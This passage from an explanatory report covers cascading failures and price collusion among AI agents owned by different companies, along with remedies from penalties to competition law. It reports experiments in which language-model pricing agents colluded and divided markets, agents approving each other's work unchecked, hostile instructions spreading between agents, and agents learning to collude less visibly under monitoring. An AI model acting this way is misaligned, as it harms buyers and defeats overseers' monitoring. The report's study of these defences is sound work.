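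Two dependent networks with an average of k links per node generally collapse when the share of nodes that survive the initial failure is below about 2.46/k. The threshold for a single network is lower, at 1/k. A single network also shrinks gradually as it nears its threshold, whereas a dependent pair can collapse all at once. *Cascading Failures in Complex Networks* (2020), a review of this research, treats abrupt collapse as the typical sign of dependence between networks.

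Close to the threshold, the collapse takes many rounds, and an observer might mistake the early ones for a minor problem. Highly connected nodes also offer less protection than they do in a single network. In a single network they usually hold things together when nodes fail at random, but in connected networks each of them may depend on a poorly connected partner that is easily cut off.

In the running example, failure can also pass back and forth between the two companies. If the logistics company loses some of its servers, the weather company produces fewer forecasts. Worse forecasts leave lorries stranded, so the logistics company earns less and may have to shut down more servers. Neither company would see this loop if it studied only its own system.

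The exact threshold does not apply here because Buldyrev and colleagues assume that every node has one partner it cannot replace, that links are random and that nobody repairs anything. The weather company could rent other servers, and it could keep working without belonging to the largest group of connected companies. Parshani, Buldyrev and Havlin showed in 2010 that the collapse becomes gradual if few enough nodes depend on the other network. Companies with alternatives are closer to that case, but those whose agents all need one model provider may be less able to adjust.

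### When agents react to their own effects

The jam that moves between two roads can die down or grow, depending on how strongly the agents react. Suppose 1,000 lorries share the roads, and traffic flows best with 500 on each. The southern road has 600, an excess of 100. Each hour, the agents together move r lorries to the other road for every lorry in excess, so after one hour the southern road's excess is 100 × (1 − r).

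If r is 0.5, the excess falls to 50, then 25. If r is 1.5, the agents move too many lorries and the southern road ends up 50 short, but the imbalance still shrinks each time. If r is 2.5, the excess goes from 100 to −150, then 225, then about −338. In the fourth hour, all 1,000 lorries are on the southern road. The swings grow whenever r is above 2.

A company that moves its ten lorries has almost no effect on traffic. The danger comes when many companies react to the same delay in the same way. Their agents affect each other through the shared roads, even if they never exchange a message. Faster agents can make this worse if they react again before their previous decision has had its full effect.

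Reid and colleagues describe a similar loop in shopping for insurance. One insurer cuts its price slightly, and many customers' agents switch to it at once. The insurer raises its price to cope with the demand, so the agents all move to the next-cheapest insurer, which then raises its price too. Human customers also look for bargains, but most don't compare every insurer each time a price changes.

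The best-known case involving computer programs is the Flash Crash of 6 May 2010. A large investor used a program to sell contracts whose value followed an index of American shares. The program set its pace by recent trading volume and ignored the price. Fast trading programs bought some of the contracts and resold them to one another within seconds. This raised the volume, so the selling program sold faster, even though the market had gained few buyers who would keep the contracts.

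Prices fell sharply, and some traders' systems stopped buying. The decline spread from these contracts to individual shares, then reversed after trading in the contracts paused for five seconds. Most prices recovered within about half an hour. Economists still dispute how much the one large order mattered compared with other traders' behaviour.

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI) cites the crash as a precedent for harmful interactions between AI systems and says it cost about $1 trillion. Reid and colleagues say share values temporarily fell by that amount, which is more accurate because most of the value returned. People who sold at the lowest prices could still have suffered real losses.

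The 2010 crash shows that programs with different owners can disrupt a market together even when none of them is faulty or hostile. It is not evidence about how today's agents would trade, because the 2010 programs followed fixed trading rules and were not language models. Language models might recognise that a price had become absurd and stop selling, but if they all stopped buying for the same reason, nobody would be left to halt the fall.

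### Failures that cross from one owner to another

The evidence on AI agents described here includes no documented cascade between owners, in which one company's failing agents cause a second company's agents to fail, and those cause a third's to fail. Lee and Tiwari simulated their outbreaks. AI Village used models from several developers, but one organisation ran the experiment. Moltbook exposed many owners' agents to hostile instructions, but nobody has shown that the instructions spread from agent to agent.

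The Hugging Face incident harmed a second company, and OpenAI's agents took on each other's goals in a way that resembles contagion inside one network. But it was not a cascade between the two companies' agents, because Hugging Face's systems were the target of the attack and did not spread it further.

Attacks through skills are closer to contagion between agents with different owners. Reid and colleagues report confirmed incidents listed in a public catalogue of software weaknesses. An altered skill can affect several companies that install it, but the harm comes from a single supplier. It would become a cascade only if the companies' agents passed the harm on to others.

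The lack of a documented cascade is only weak reassurance. Few companies had deliberately connected their agents by mid-2026, so a failure had few connections to spread through. A cascade would also be hard to recognise. One company might notice an odd request, another an unexpected payment and a third a tool that had stopped working. Unless they compared logs, they would probably record three small, unrelated faults.

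*From Thinker to Society* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), a review of security research on agents, finds that defences against failures of whole groups lag behind those for single agents. A company can test whether its own agent obeys a hostile message, but it can't measure alone how many more agents will obey it, because that also depends on its partners' agents and how many links they have.

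## What can be done where networks join

A company can filter the messages its own agents read, but it can't make its partners do the same. Some measures against collusion and cascades work when one owner adopts them alone. Others need an agreement between companies, action by the operator of a shared marketplace or payment system, or a law. Reid and colleagues note who can apply each control.

### What one owner can do

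An owner decides which tools its agents have, what they may spend and whom they may deal with. If the logistics company's routing agent can't make payments, a hostile instruction to send money fails even if the agent tries to follow it. The company can also cap the agent's actions, tool calls and spending per hour, and set aside any text in a partner's file that looks like an instruction. For tasks that don't need an autonomous agent, Reid and colleagues suggest using a fixed sequence of steps that calls a language model.

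An owner can also keep secrets from the agent. Reid and colleagues describe agents that work with placeholders such as "date of birth", while separate software fills in the real values that a particular recipient may see. The agent can't reveal the date because it never receives it. This wouldn't protect the highest price a buyer will pay, though, because the agent needs that figure to bargain.

Owners have some reason to take these precautions because a cascade can cost them money, but they don't bear the losses they pass on to others. Suppose a filter costs the weather company $10 a month and prevents average monthly losses of $6 for the company and $20 for its partners. The group as a whole would gain $16 a month, but the company would lose $4 if it paid for the filter alone. Its partners would have to share the cost or make the company liable for the damage.

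When an agent colludes, its owner often has a reason to let it continue. In the earlier example, each seller earned 10 a month by colluding and 6 by competing. An owner that discovers its agent is colluding would lose 4 a month by stopping it, and the customers who are harmed can't see the agent's logs. Reid and colleagues point out that collusion, unlike most failures they describe, typically benefits the company that runs the agent. An owner has more reason to look for collusion that harms the owner itself, as when two agents approve each other's work without checking it.

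### What companies can agree on

Because of this, Reid and colleagues want shared agreements to require every participant to monitor its agents for collusion and share the results. An agreement can also define terms such as "deadline", commit the companies to test their agents together, and require each to report incidents that could affect the others.

Purchases can also be made easier to undo. In one of Reid and colleagues' examples, a company authorises its agent to spend $20,000 on servers, then notices the mistake and cuts the limit to $10,000 while the agent is still negotiating. The agent checks its limit only at the start, so it closes a deal above the new limit. If both agents had to restate the terms and confirm their authority before the deal became binding, the company could catch the error. A cooling-off period would let it cancel afterwards.

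Agreements between rivals need more care. If two weather companies monitored each other for collusion, each would see the other's prices sooner and in more detail, which would make a price agreement easier to keep. They could avoid this by sending their records to an independent party that doesn't sell forecasts.

### Five families of measures against collusion

Idowu and colleagues sort the measures people use against collusion into five groups and propose a version of each for AI agents. Most of these measures need someone with authority over the sellers, such as a marketplace operator or a competition regulator.

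**Sanctions** make collusion unprofitable. In 2016 the European Commission fined a group of lorry makers €2.93 billion for coordinating prices. A marketplace could penalise an agent for colluding by lowering its score, removing its access to tools, restricting it to small deals or excluding it permanently. In a simulation that Idowu and colleagues cite, learning programs almost stopped colluding once they faced a large enough penalty for charging more than the market average.

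However, it is hard to decide whom to punish. High prices may result from several agents responding to each other, with no single decision to blame. An owner can also easily copy or modify an agent, so penalties have to apply to the owner. If the operator penalises every kind of coordination, agents may also avoid harmless arrangements, such as a joint order that saves everyone money.

**Leniency** rewards the first member of a cartel to confess. The lorry maker MAN avoided a fine of around €1.2 billion by revealing its cartel to the European Commission. Idowu and colleagues describe a 2023 proposal by Banerjee that applies the same idea to pricing agents. The operator promises to top up the revenue of the first seller to cut its price, but only if the other sellers retaliate.

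With the profits given earlier, each seller earns 10 a month if neither undercuts the other. A seller that undercuts its rival earns 15 for a month, then 6 a month if the rival retaliates. If the operator makes up the missing 4, the seller loses nothing from retaliation and earns more by cutting its price at once. Its rival can work this out too, so both should cut their prices before the operator has to pay anything.

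This should work against sellers that keep prices high to avoid a price war. But most of the language models that Tran and Yu tested kept prices high without any threat of one, so a guarantee against retaliation would give them no new reason to cut prices. Confession has a similar limit, because an agent can collude without any internal record that identifies its behaviour as collusion. An operator also has to check every report, since a seller could gain by falsely accusing a rival.

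**Monitoring and auditing** can reveal patterns that competition would rarely produce. In public procurement, software trained on past cartel cases can pick out suspicious tenders, and some of this software also works in countries whose data was not used to train it. Agents can leave better evidence than people because an operator can log the agents' messages, prices, tool calls and memory. An auditor can also rerun an episode with communication between the agents removed to see whether they still coordinate.

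But two agents with similar training may act alike without coordinating, and nobody knows what competition would look like in a new kind of market. Reid and colleagues also warn owners not to train agents to satisfy the monitor, because the agents may learn to collude less visibly.

**Market design** changes a market's conditions to make collusion harder to sustain. In an open auction, bidders can see a rival break an agreement and respond at once, so competition specialists often recommend sealed bids. When the European Commission found that container shipping companies were announcing future price rises, it made them stop publishing prices they weren't bound to charge. In France, three mobile operators avoided offering cheap plans until a fourth, Free Mobile, entered in 2012. All three then launched low-cost brands.

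To make collusion harder, a marketplace for agents could hide or delay information about rivals' prices, regularly change which agents meet, or admit new sellers. But honest partners also need to recognise each other and see who delivered, so the same changes can weaken the cooperation that repeated dealings support.

**Governance** covers who oversees whom. Public buyers sometimes make bidders certify that they haven't consulted competitors, and some regulators rotate staff so that nobody gets too close to the companies they oversee. For AI agents, Idowu and colleagues recommend having one team tune an agent for profit and another set the thresholds for detecting collusion. They also want new systems to begin in simulations and small trials, with a person able to stop them. The main obstacle is that people can't review millions of dealings a day, and automated overseers may have blind spots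 of their own.

### A written ban and enforced rules

Two experiments in 2026 tested whether such measures work on language models. *Institutional AI* (Bracale Syrnikov, Pierucci and colleagues, 2026) used a market with two firms and two goods, modelled on an earlier experiment by Lin and colleagues. Each firm decides how much of each good to make, and the price of a good is $100 minus 50 cents for every unit of it that the two firms make. One firm can make the first good for $40 a unit and the second for $50, and the other firm's costs are reversed.

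If the firms compete, each makes about 47 units of the good it can produce more cheaply and 27 of the other, and both goods sell for about $63. If each firm instead makes 60 units of its cheaper good and none of the other, which economists call market division, both prices rise to $70 and each firm's profit rises from about $1,444 to $1,800 a round.

The agents played under three conditions. In the first, they had no rules against collusion. In the second, their instructions banned collusion and market division, but the ban was not enforced. In the third, a published file listed the rules, the penalties and how agents could regain good standing.

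A program that didn't use a language model checked each round for patterns such as firms changing output together or one firm dominating the market for a good. A second program applied penalties, starting with a warning and moving to fines of 35, 75 or 100 per cent of a round's profit, with a minimum of $200. It could also bar a firm from the market for several rounds. The agents saw their current status before every decision.

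The experiment paired each of GPT-5 Mini, Grok-4 Fast and Gemini 2.5 Flash with itself and with the other two. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues ran each set of conditions 90 times and rated the collusion in each run from 0 (no evidence) to 4 (severe).

| | No rules | Written ban | Enforced rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Average rating** | 3.10 | 3.02 | 1.82 |
| **Runs rated strong or severe** | 71.1% | 68.9% | 24.4% |
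| **Runs rated severe** | 50.0% | 44.4% | 5.6% |

The ban made no reliable difference. The average rating fell from 3.20 to 2.40 for pairs of Grok-4 Fast but rose from 2.93 to 3.60 for pairs of GPT-5 Mini. Enforcement lowered the rating for every combination of models. Pairs of different models colluded about as much as pairs of the same model, which is evidence against relying on diversity alone.

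Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues explain the effect of enforcement with a simple condition. Let p be the chance that collusion leads to a penalty, S the expected loss from that penalty, and Δπ the extra profit from colluding. Enforcement should deter a firm that only wants profit when

pS ≥ Δπ.

In this market, full market division adds about $356 a round. If the penalty is a single fine of 35 per cent of $1,800, or $630, the chance of a fine has to be at least 56 per cent to offset that gain. If the fine takes the whole $1,800, a 20 per cent chance is enough.

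The threat alone was rarely enough. The program issued 303 warnings and 427 fines and took some action in 81 of the 90 runs. The first penalty took effect around the fifth round, so the agents may have learned more from the penalties than from the published rules.

The ratings also don't measure harm to buyers. They depend on how far each firm specialised and how concentrated each market was. The enforcement program monitored both, so the result shows that agents did less of what they were fined for.

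In Lin and colleagues' experiment, firms often settled at about 80 units of one good and 5 of the other. Under the market's pricing formula, each good would then sell for $57.50, below the competitive price of $63. A run can therefore count as severe collusion even though buyers pay less than they would under competition. Total profit was 16 per cent lower with enforcement than without rules, but fines account for part of that drop.

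### Warnings, damages and a new seller

In *Mitigating Emergent Collusion in LLM Pricing Agents*, Garra (2026) measured prices directly. Two sellers running on DeepSeek-V3.1 competed for 300 rounds in the market that Fish and colleagues had used. One version of the agents' instructions included a rule against undermining profitability. The other included a reminder that lower prices usually lead to more sales.

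Garra compared three measures. The first was a warning in the instructions that somebody was monitoring the market. The second deducted damages from the sellers' profits. The third added another seller, which set random prices around the two-seller competitive price of about $1.47.

The damages were based on a running total of each seller's overcharges, from every round in which it charged more than the competitive price. The deduction was that total multiplied by the chance of detection, which rose with the average price. The design follows a 2005 model by the economist Joseph Harrington. In his model, a fixed fine doesn't affect the price that a cartel eventually settles on, but damages based on the overcharge lower it, because the cartel owes less if it overcharges less.

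The table gives results for the instructions that led to high prices. The price level again runs from 0 (competitive) to 1 (monopoly).

| Measure | Average price | Price level | Runs above the competitive price |
|---|---|---|---|
| **None** | $1.73 | 0.57 | 7 of 7 |
| **Warning** | $1.58 | 0.24 | 6 of 7 |
| **Damages** | $1.51 | 0.08 | 3 of 7 |
| **Random new seller** | $1.33 | −0.37 | 0 of 7 |

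The last row uses a lower competitive price of about $1.38, because a third seller adds competition. The new seller lowered prices the most, but partly by taking customers, as any competitor would. Prices below the competitive level aren't clearly a success either, since sellers could struggle to stay in business.

The agents didn't know the formula for damages, and Garra found no clear sign in their plans that they recognised a penalty. They seem to have learned from their results that they earned less when they charged high prices. Learning this way is useful if an authority can't rely on agents to understand the law. But Garra could calculate the competitive price from the simulation's formula, while a real authority would have to estimate it and might penalise a seller whose costs had risen.

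The exact sizes of these effects are uncertain because there were only seven runs for each condition and only one model. Still, consequences worked better than words in both experiments. Garra's warning may have done more than the written ban because it mentioned monitoring, which implies that there might be consequences. Neither experiment forced a seller to cheat, so they don't show whether the measures would break up collusion that relies on a threat of punishment.

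### Delays, circuit breakers and limits on links

The operator of a shared system can also slow a cascade, for example by making agents wait before a decision takes effect. Reid and colleagues recommend this because it gives companies, regulators and other agents time to respond. But a delay can make matters worse if the agents then act on old information.

Suppose the agents in the earlier example, which send lorries down two roads, move 1.5 lorries for every lorry in excess. If they use current traffic counts, the imbalance shrinks each hour. If they use counts from an hour earlier, an excess of 100 stays at 100 for an hour, then goes to −50, −200, −125, 175 and 363, and the swings keep growing. The wait therefore helps only if each agent checks the latest count before it makes its move.

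The operator could also let fewer agents react at once. Suppose the agents would otherwise move 2.5 lorries for every lorry in excess, which causes growing swings. If the operator approves two in five requests each hour, the agents move one lorry for each in excess, and the imbalance disappears within an hour.

A circuit breaker pauses activity when some measurement crosses a limit. Reid and colleagues suggest several levels of response, from slowing service to stopping it completely. In the earlier outbreak, where each compromised agent compromised 1.5 others, the instruction reached an average of about 8 agents in three steps and 171 in ten. If each step takes a minute, a person who needs ten minutes to decide will be too late, so the first response has to be automatic.

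Pauses can also do harm. If a false alarm stops the weather company's agents during an ice storm, the logistics company loses its forecasts when it needs them most. A gradual slowdown does less damage than a complete stop and gives staff time to check whether the alarm is real.

Operators also have to decide how much to reveal. Reid and colleagues want to keep the exact triggers for limits on shared resources secret so that agents don't adapt to them, whereas *Institutional AI* relied on public rules. An operator could publish what it forbids and the penalties, but not the exact level that triggers a pause. Owners would then find it harder to check whether a pause was fair, so they would need an independent body that could see the trigger.

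Nobody can halt a cascade that runs through several platforms. Reid and colleagues report that no standards body has brought the platforms' operators together to arrange a joint stop, and that it is unclear what legal protection an operator would have if it interrupted other companies' business. A government could settle the legal question in advance.

Limits on links between networks can reduce the damage before anyone notices a problem. A company can restrict how many outside agents its own agents deal with, which gives a hostile instruction fewer routes to spread. It can also cap how much each partner owes it. If it has $10 in reserve and no partner owes it more than $2, four partners can default completely and it will still have at least $2 left.

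These two limits conflict. A company that accepts only small debts needs more partners to do the same amount of business, and any partner's agents could pass on a hostile instruction. Fixed message formats ease the conflict because a forecast sent as forty temperatures in numbered fields leaves much less room for an instruction than a page of text does.

### Logs that several owners can join

Suppose a hostile instruction on a web page passes from the weather company's agent to the logistics company's, and then causes an unexpected payment at a port. Reid and colleagues propose signed logs that investigators can join across owners. In this example they would work as follows:

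1. A shared identity system ties each agent to an accountable principal.
2. Each message carries a task identifier and a label for where its content came from, and agents keep the label when they pass the content on.
3. Each company records its own agents' actions and signs the records with a private key, so that anyone can detect a later change.
4. After an incident, the companies give the relevant records to an investigator, who uses the identifiers and labels to trace the payment back to the web page.

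Once a company signs a record, it can't offer a different version of events later, but the record may still be false. It may also be incomplete, because a language model that summarises a page may lose track of which sentence influenced it.

Joined logs shorten the search for a cascade's source, though they don't stop the cascade. They can also reveal customers' data, prices and trade secrets, and legal duties may prevent some companies from sharing these. Companies could instead keep their own logs and release only the records for a particular task. That protects more information but makes it harder to notice a pattern before anyone reports an incident.

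### What competition law prohibits

Private measures can't be relied on where every seller profits from high prices, so enforcement falls to the state. In the United States, Section 1 of the Sherman Act prohibits agreements that restrain trade. Mondaq's *Algorithmic Price-Fixing* explains that parallel conduct, such as two sellers matching each other's prices, isn't enough to prove a violation. A court also needs evidence of an agreement, or "plus factors" that suggest the sellers coordinated rather than decided independently.

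Sellers whose agents agree on minimum prices in a chat channel leave the kind of evidence used to enforce this law. If the agents only watch and match each other's prices, there is generally no such evidence, even if they punish price cuts as effectively as any cartel.

Shared pricing software falls between the two. Rivals may never contact each other but may all give confidential data to one supplier, which recommends prices to each of them. Lawyers call this a hub-and-spoke conspiracy, with the supplier as the hub. Mondaq describes the theory as far from foolproof because the competitors may have no direct agreement with each other.

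The best-known case involves RealPage, a Texas company whose software recommends rents to landlords each day. The federal government sued it, alleging that the software used confidential data from competing landlords and helped them raise rents. According to Fortune (2025), the two sides announced a settlement on 24 November 2025 in which RealPage paid no damages and admitted no wrongdoing. The case therefore didn't establish whether landlords who followed the same software's recommendations had made an agreement.

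Under the settlement, RealPage must stop using competitors' confidential data in its software's rent recommendations and stop training its models on data from active leases, according to MLex's *RealPage settlement with US DOJ, states gets final approval* (2026). The company must also end the market surveys it used to gather such information, ProPublica reports. A judge approved the settlement in May 2026. Greystar, a landlord that manages over 820,000 homes, settled separately and agreed to pay nine states $7 million, according to Courthouse News.

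These terms restrict the data the software uses but don't cap rents. They would stop two weather companies from pooling their confidential sales figures through one pricing agent, but wouldn't affect two companies whose agents use the same language model and only public prices, which is close to the case Cao and Hu analysed.

Several states have gone further. California's law, in force since 1 January 2026, covers any "common pricing algorithm", meaning a method used by two or more parties that relies on competitors' data to influence prices. It prohibits using or distributing such an algorithm as part of an agreement to restrain trade. It also prohibits coercing anyone to adopt the recommended price, although National Law Review's *Algorithmic Pricing Under Fire* notes that the law doesn't define coercion.

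The law's legislative history indicates that it applies to both public and private data, according to A&O Shearman's *California Trains Its Sights On Algorithmic Collusion* (2026). Plaintiffs also don't have to allege facts at the outset that rule out independent decisions, though this may change little because most California courts already took this approach. The main prohibition still requires an agreement, so it probably doesn't cover agents that learn separately to match prices.

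New York and Connecticut have restricted rent-setting software. New York bans software that bases its recommendations on anyone's data but the user's own, while Connecticut allows public data. RealPage has challenged New York's law as a violation of free speech. As of January 2026, the state had agreed not to enforce the law against RealPage or its customers until a court ruled on the company's request to block it, according to Mondaq's *New York Algorithmic Pricing Law Enacted As Other Jurisdictions Weigh Controls*.

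A federal bill, the Preventing Algorithmic Collusion Act of 2025, would have courts presume an agreement when companies share competitively sensitive information through a pricing algorithm. That would make hub-and-spoke cases easier to prove, but the presumption would not cover companies that shared no such information. In January 2026 the bill was still before a Senate committee.

### When there is no public price

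All these rules are easier to enforce when investigators can see prices. Petrol stations display their prices to everyone, which let researchers study the effect of pricing software in Germany. If agents negotiate every sale in private, there may be no list price. A weather company's agent that pays $90 for a night of computing time doesn't know what other buyers paid. The price might be high because the sellers colluded, the seller's costs were high, or the buyer had a weaker agent.

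Private prices can also make collusion harder to sustain, because sellers can't easily see when a rival undercuts them. But this protection disappears if the sellers' agents all report to the same supplier, which can see deals that buyers and investigators can't.

An operator could store the final terms of each deal and make them available to a competition authority but not to rival sellers. The authority could then compare prices without helping sellers monitor each other. This is practical on a marketplace like Sberbank's, where deals already pass through one system. Agents that meet on the open web have no operator to keep such records, so a law would have to require their owners to keep them.

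### How the measures affect each other

A measure that reduces one risk can increase another or hinder honest trade. Systems built on different models, for example, are less likely to fail in the same way at the same time, and Keppo and colleagues found that some differences between sellers lowered prices. But such systems may also be more likely to interpret an undefined word such as "deadline" differently. The table draws on the experimental results and the reasoning above, but its entries for cascades rest mostly on reasoning.

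| Measure | Useful cooperation | Collusion | Cascades |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Fewer tools and permissions** | Agents can complete fewer tasks alone | Little effect unless agents lose a channel they use to collude | Each compromised agent does less damage |
| **Fixed message formats** | Fewer misunderstandings, but less room for unusual requests | Harder to make open agreements, but agents can still watch prices | Less room for hostile instructions |
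| **Different models** | More misunderstandings | May weaken it, but the evidence is mixed | Fewer identical failures |
| **Hidden or delayed prices** | Harder to compare offers if buyers can't see prices either | Harder to notice and punish a price cut | Agents may act on old information |
| **Frequent changes of partner** | Weaker reputations and less reason to keep promises | Harder to sustain | A hostile instruction may reach more agents |
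| **Written ban or warning** | Almost no cost | Weak and inconsistent effect | No effect unless it covers the cause |
| **Enforced penalties** | May discourage harmless coordination | Large reductions in two simulated markets | Can make owners pay for losses they pass on |
| **Leniency for informers** | Partners may trust each other less | Works best where sellers fear retaliation | Can bring faults to light sooner if it covers them |
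| **New sellers** | More choice for buyers | Lower prices in one small experiment | A possible backup, but also another link |
| **Delays with a fresh check** | Slower deals, but more time to correct mistakes | A price cut can win more customers before rivals match it | Smaller swings and more time to respond |
| **Circuit breakers** | False alarms interrupt honest trade | Little lasting effect | Can stop the spread if they act early enough |
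| **Limits on links and debts** | Fewer partners or smaller deals | Small, stable groups may find it easier to collude | Slower contagion, but less sharing of small losses |
| **Joined logs** | Easier to settle disputes, but a risk to trade secrets | Evidence for investigators, but a help to colluders if rivals can read them | Quicker to find the source |
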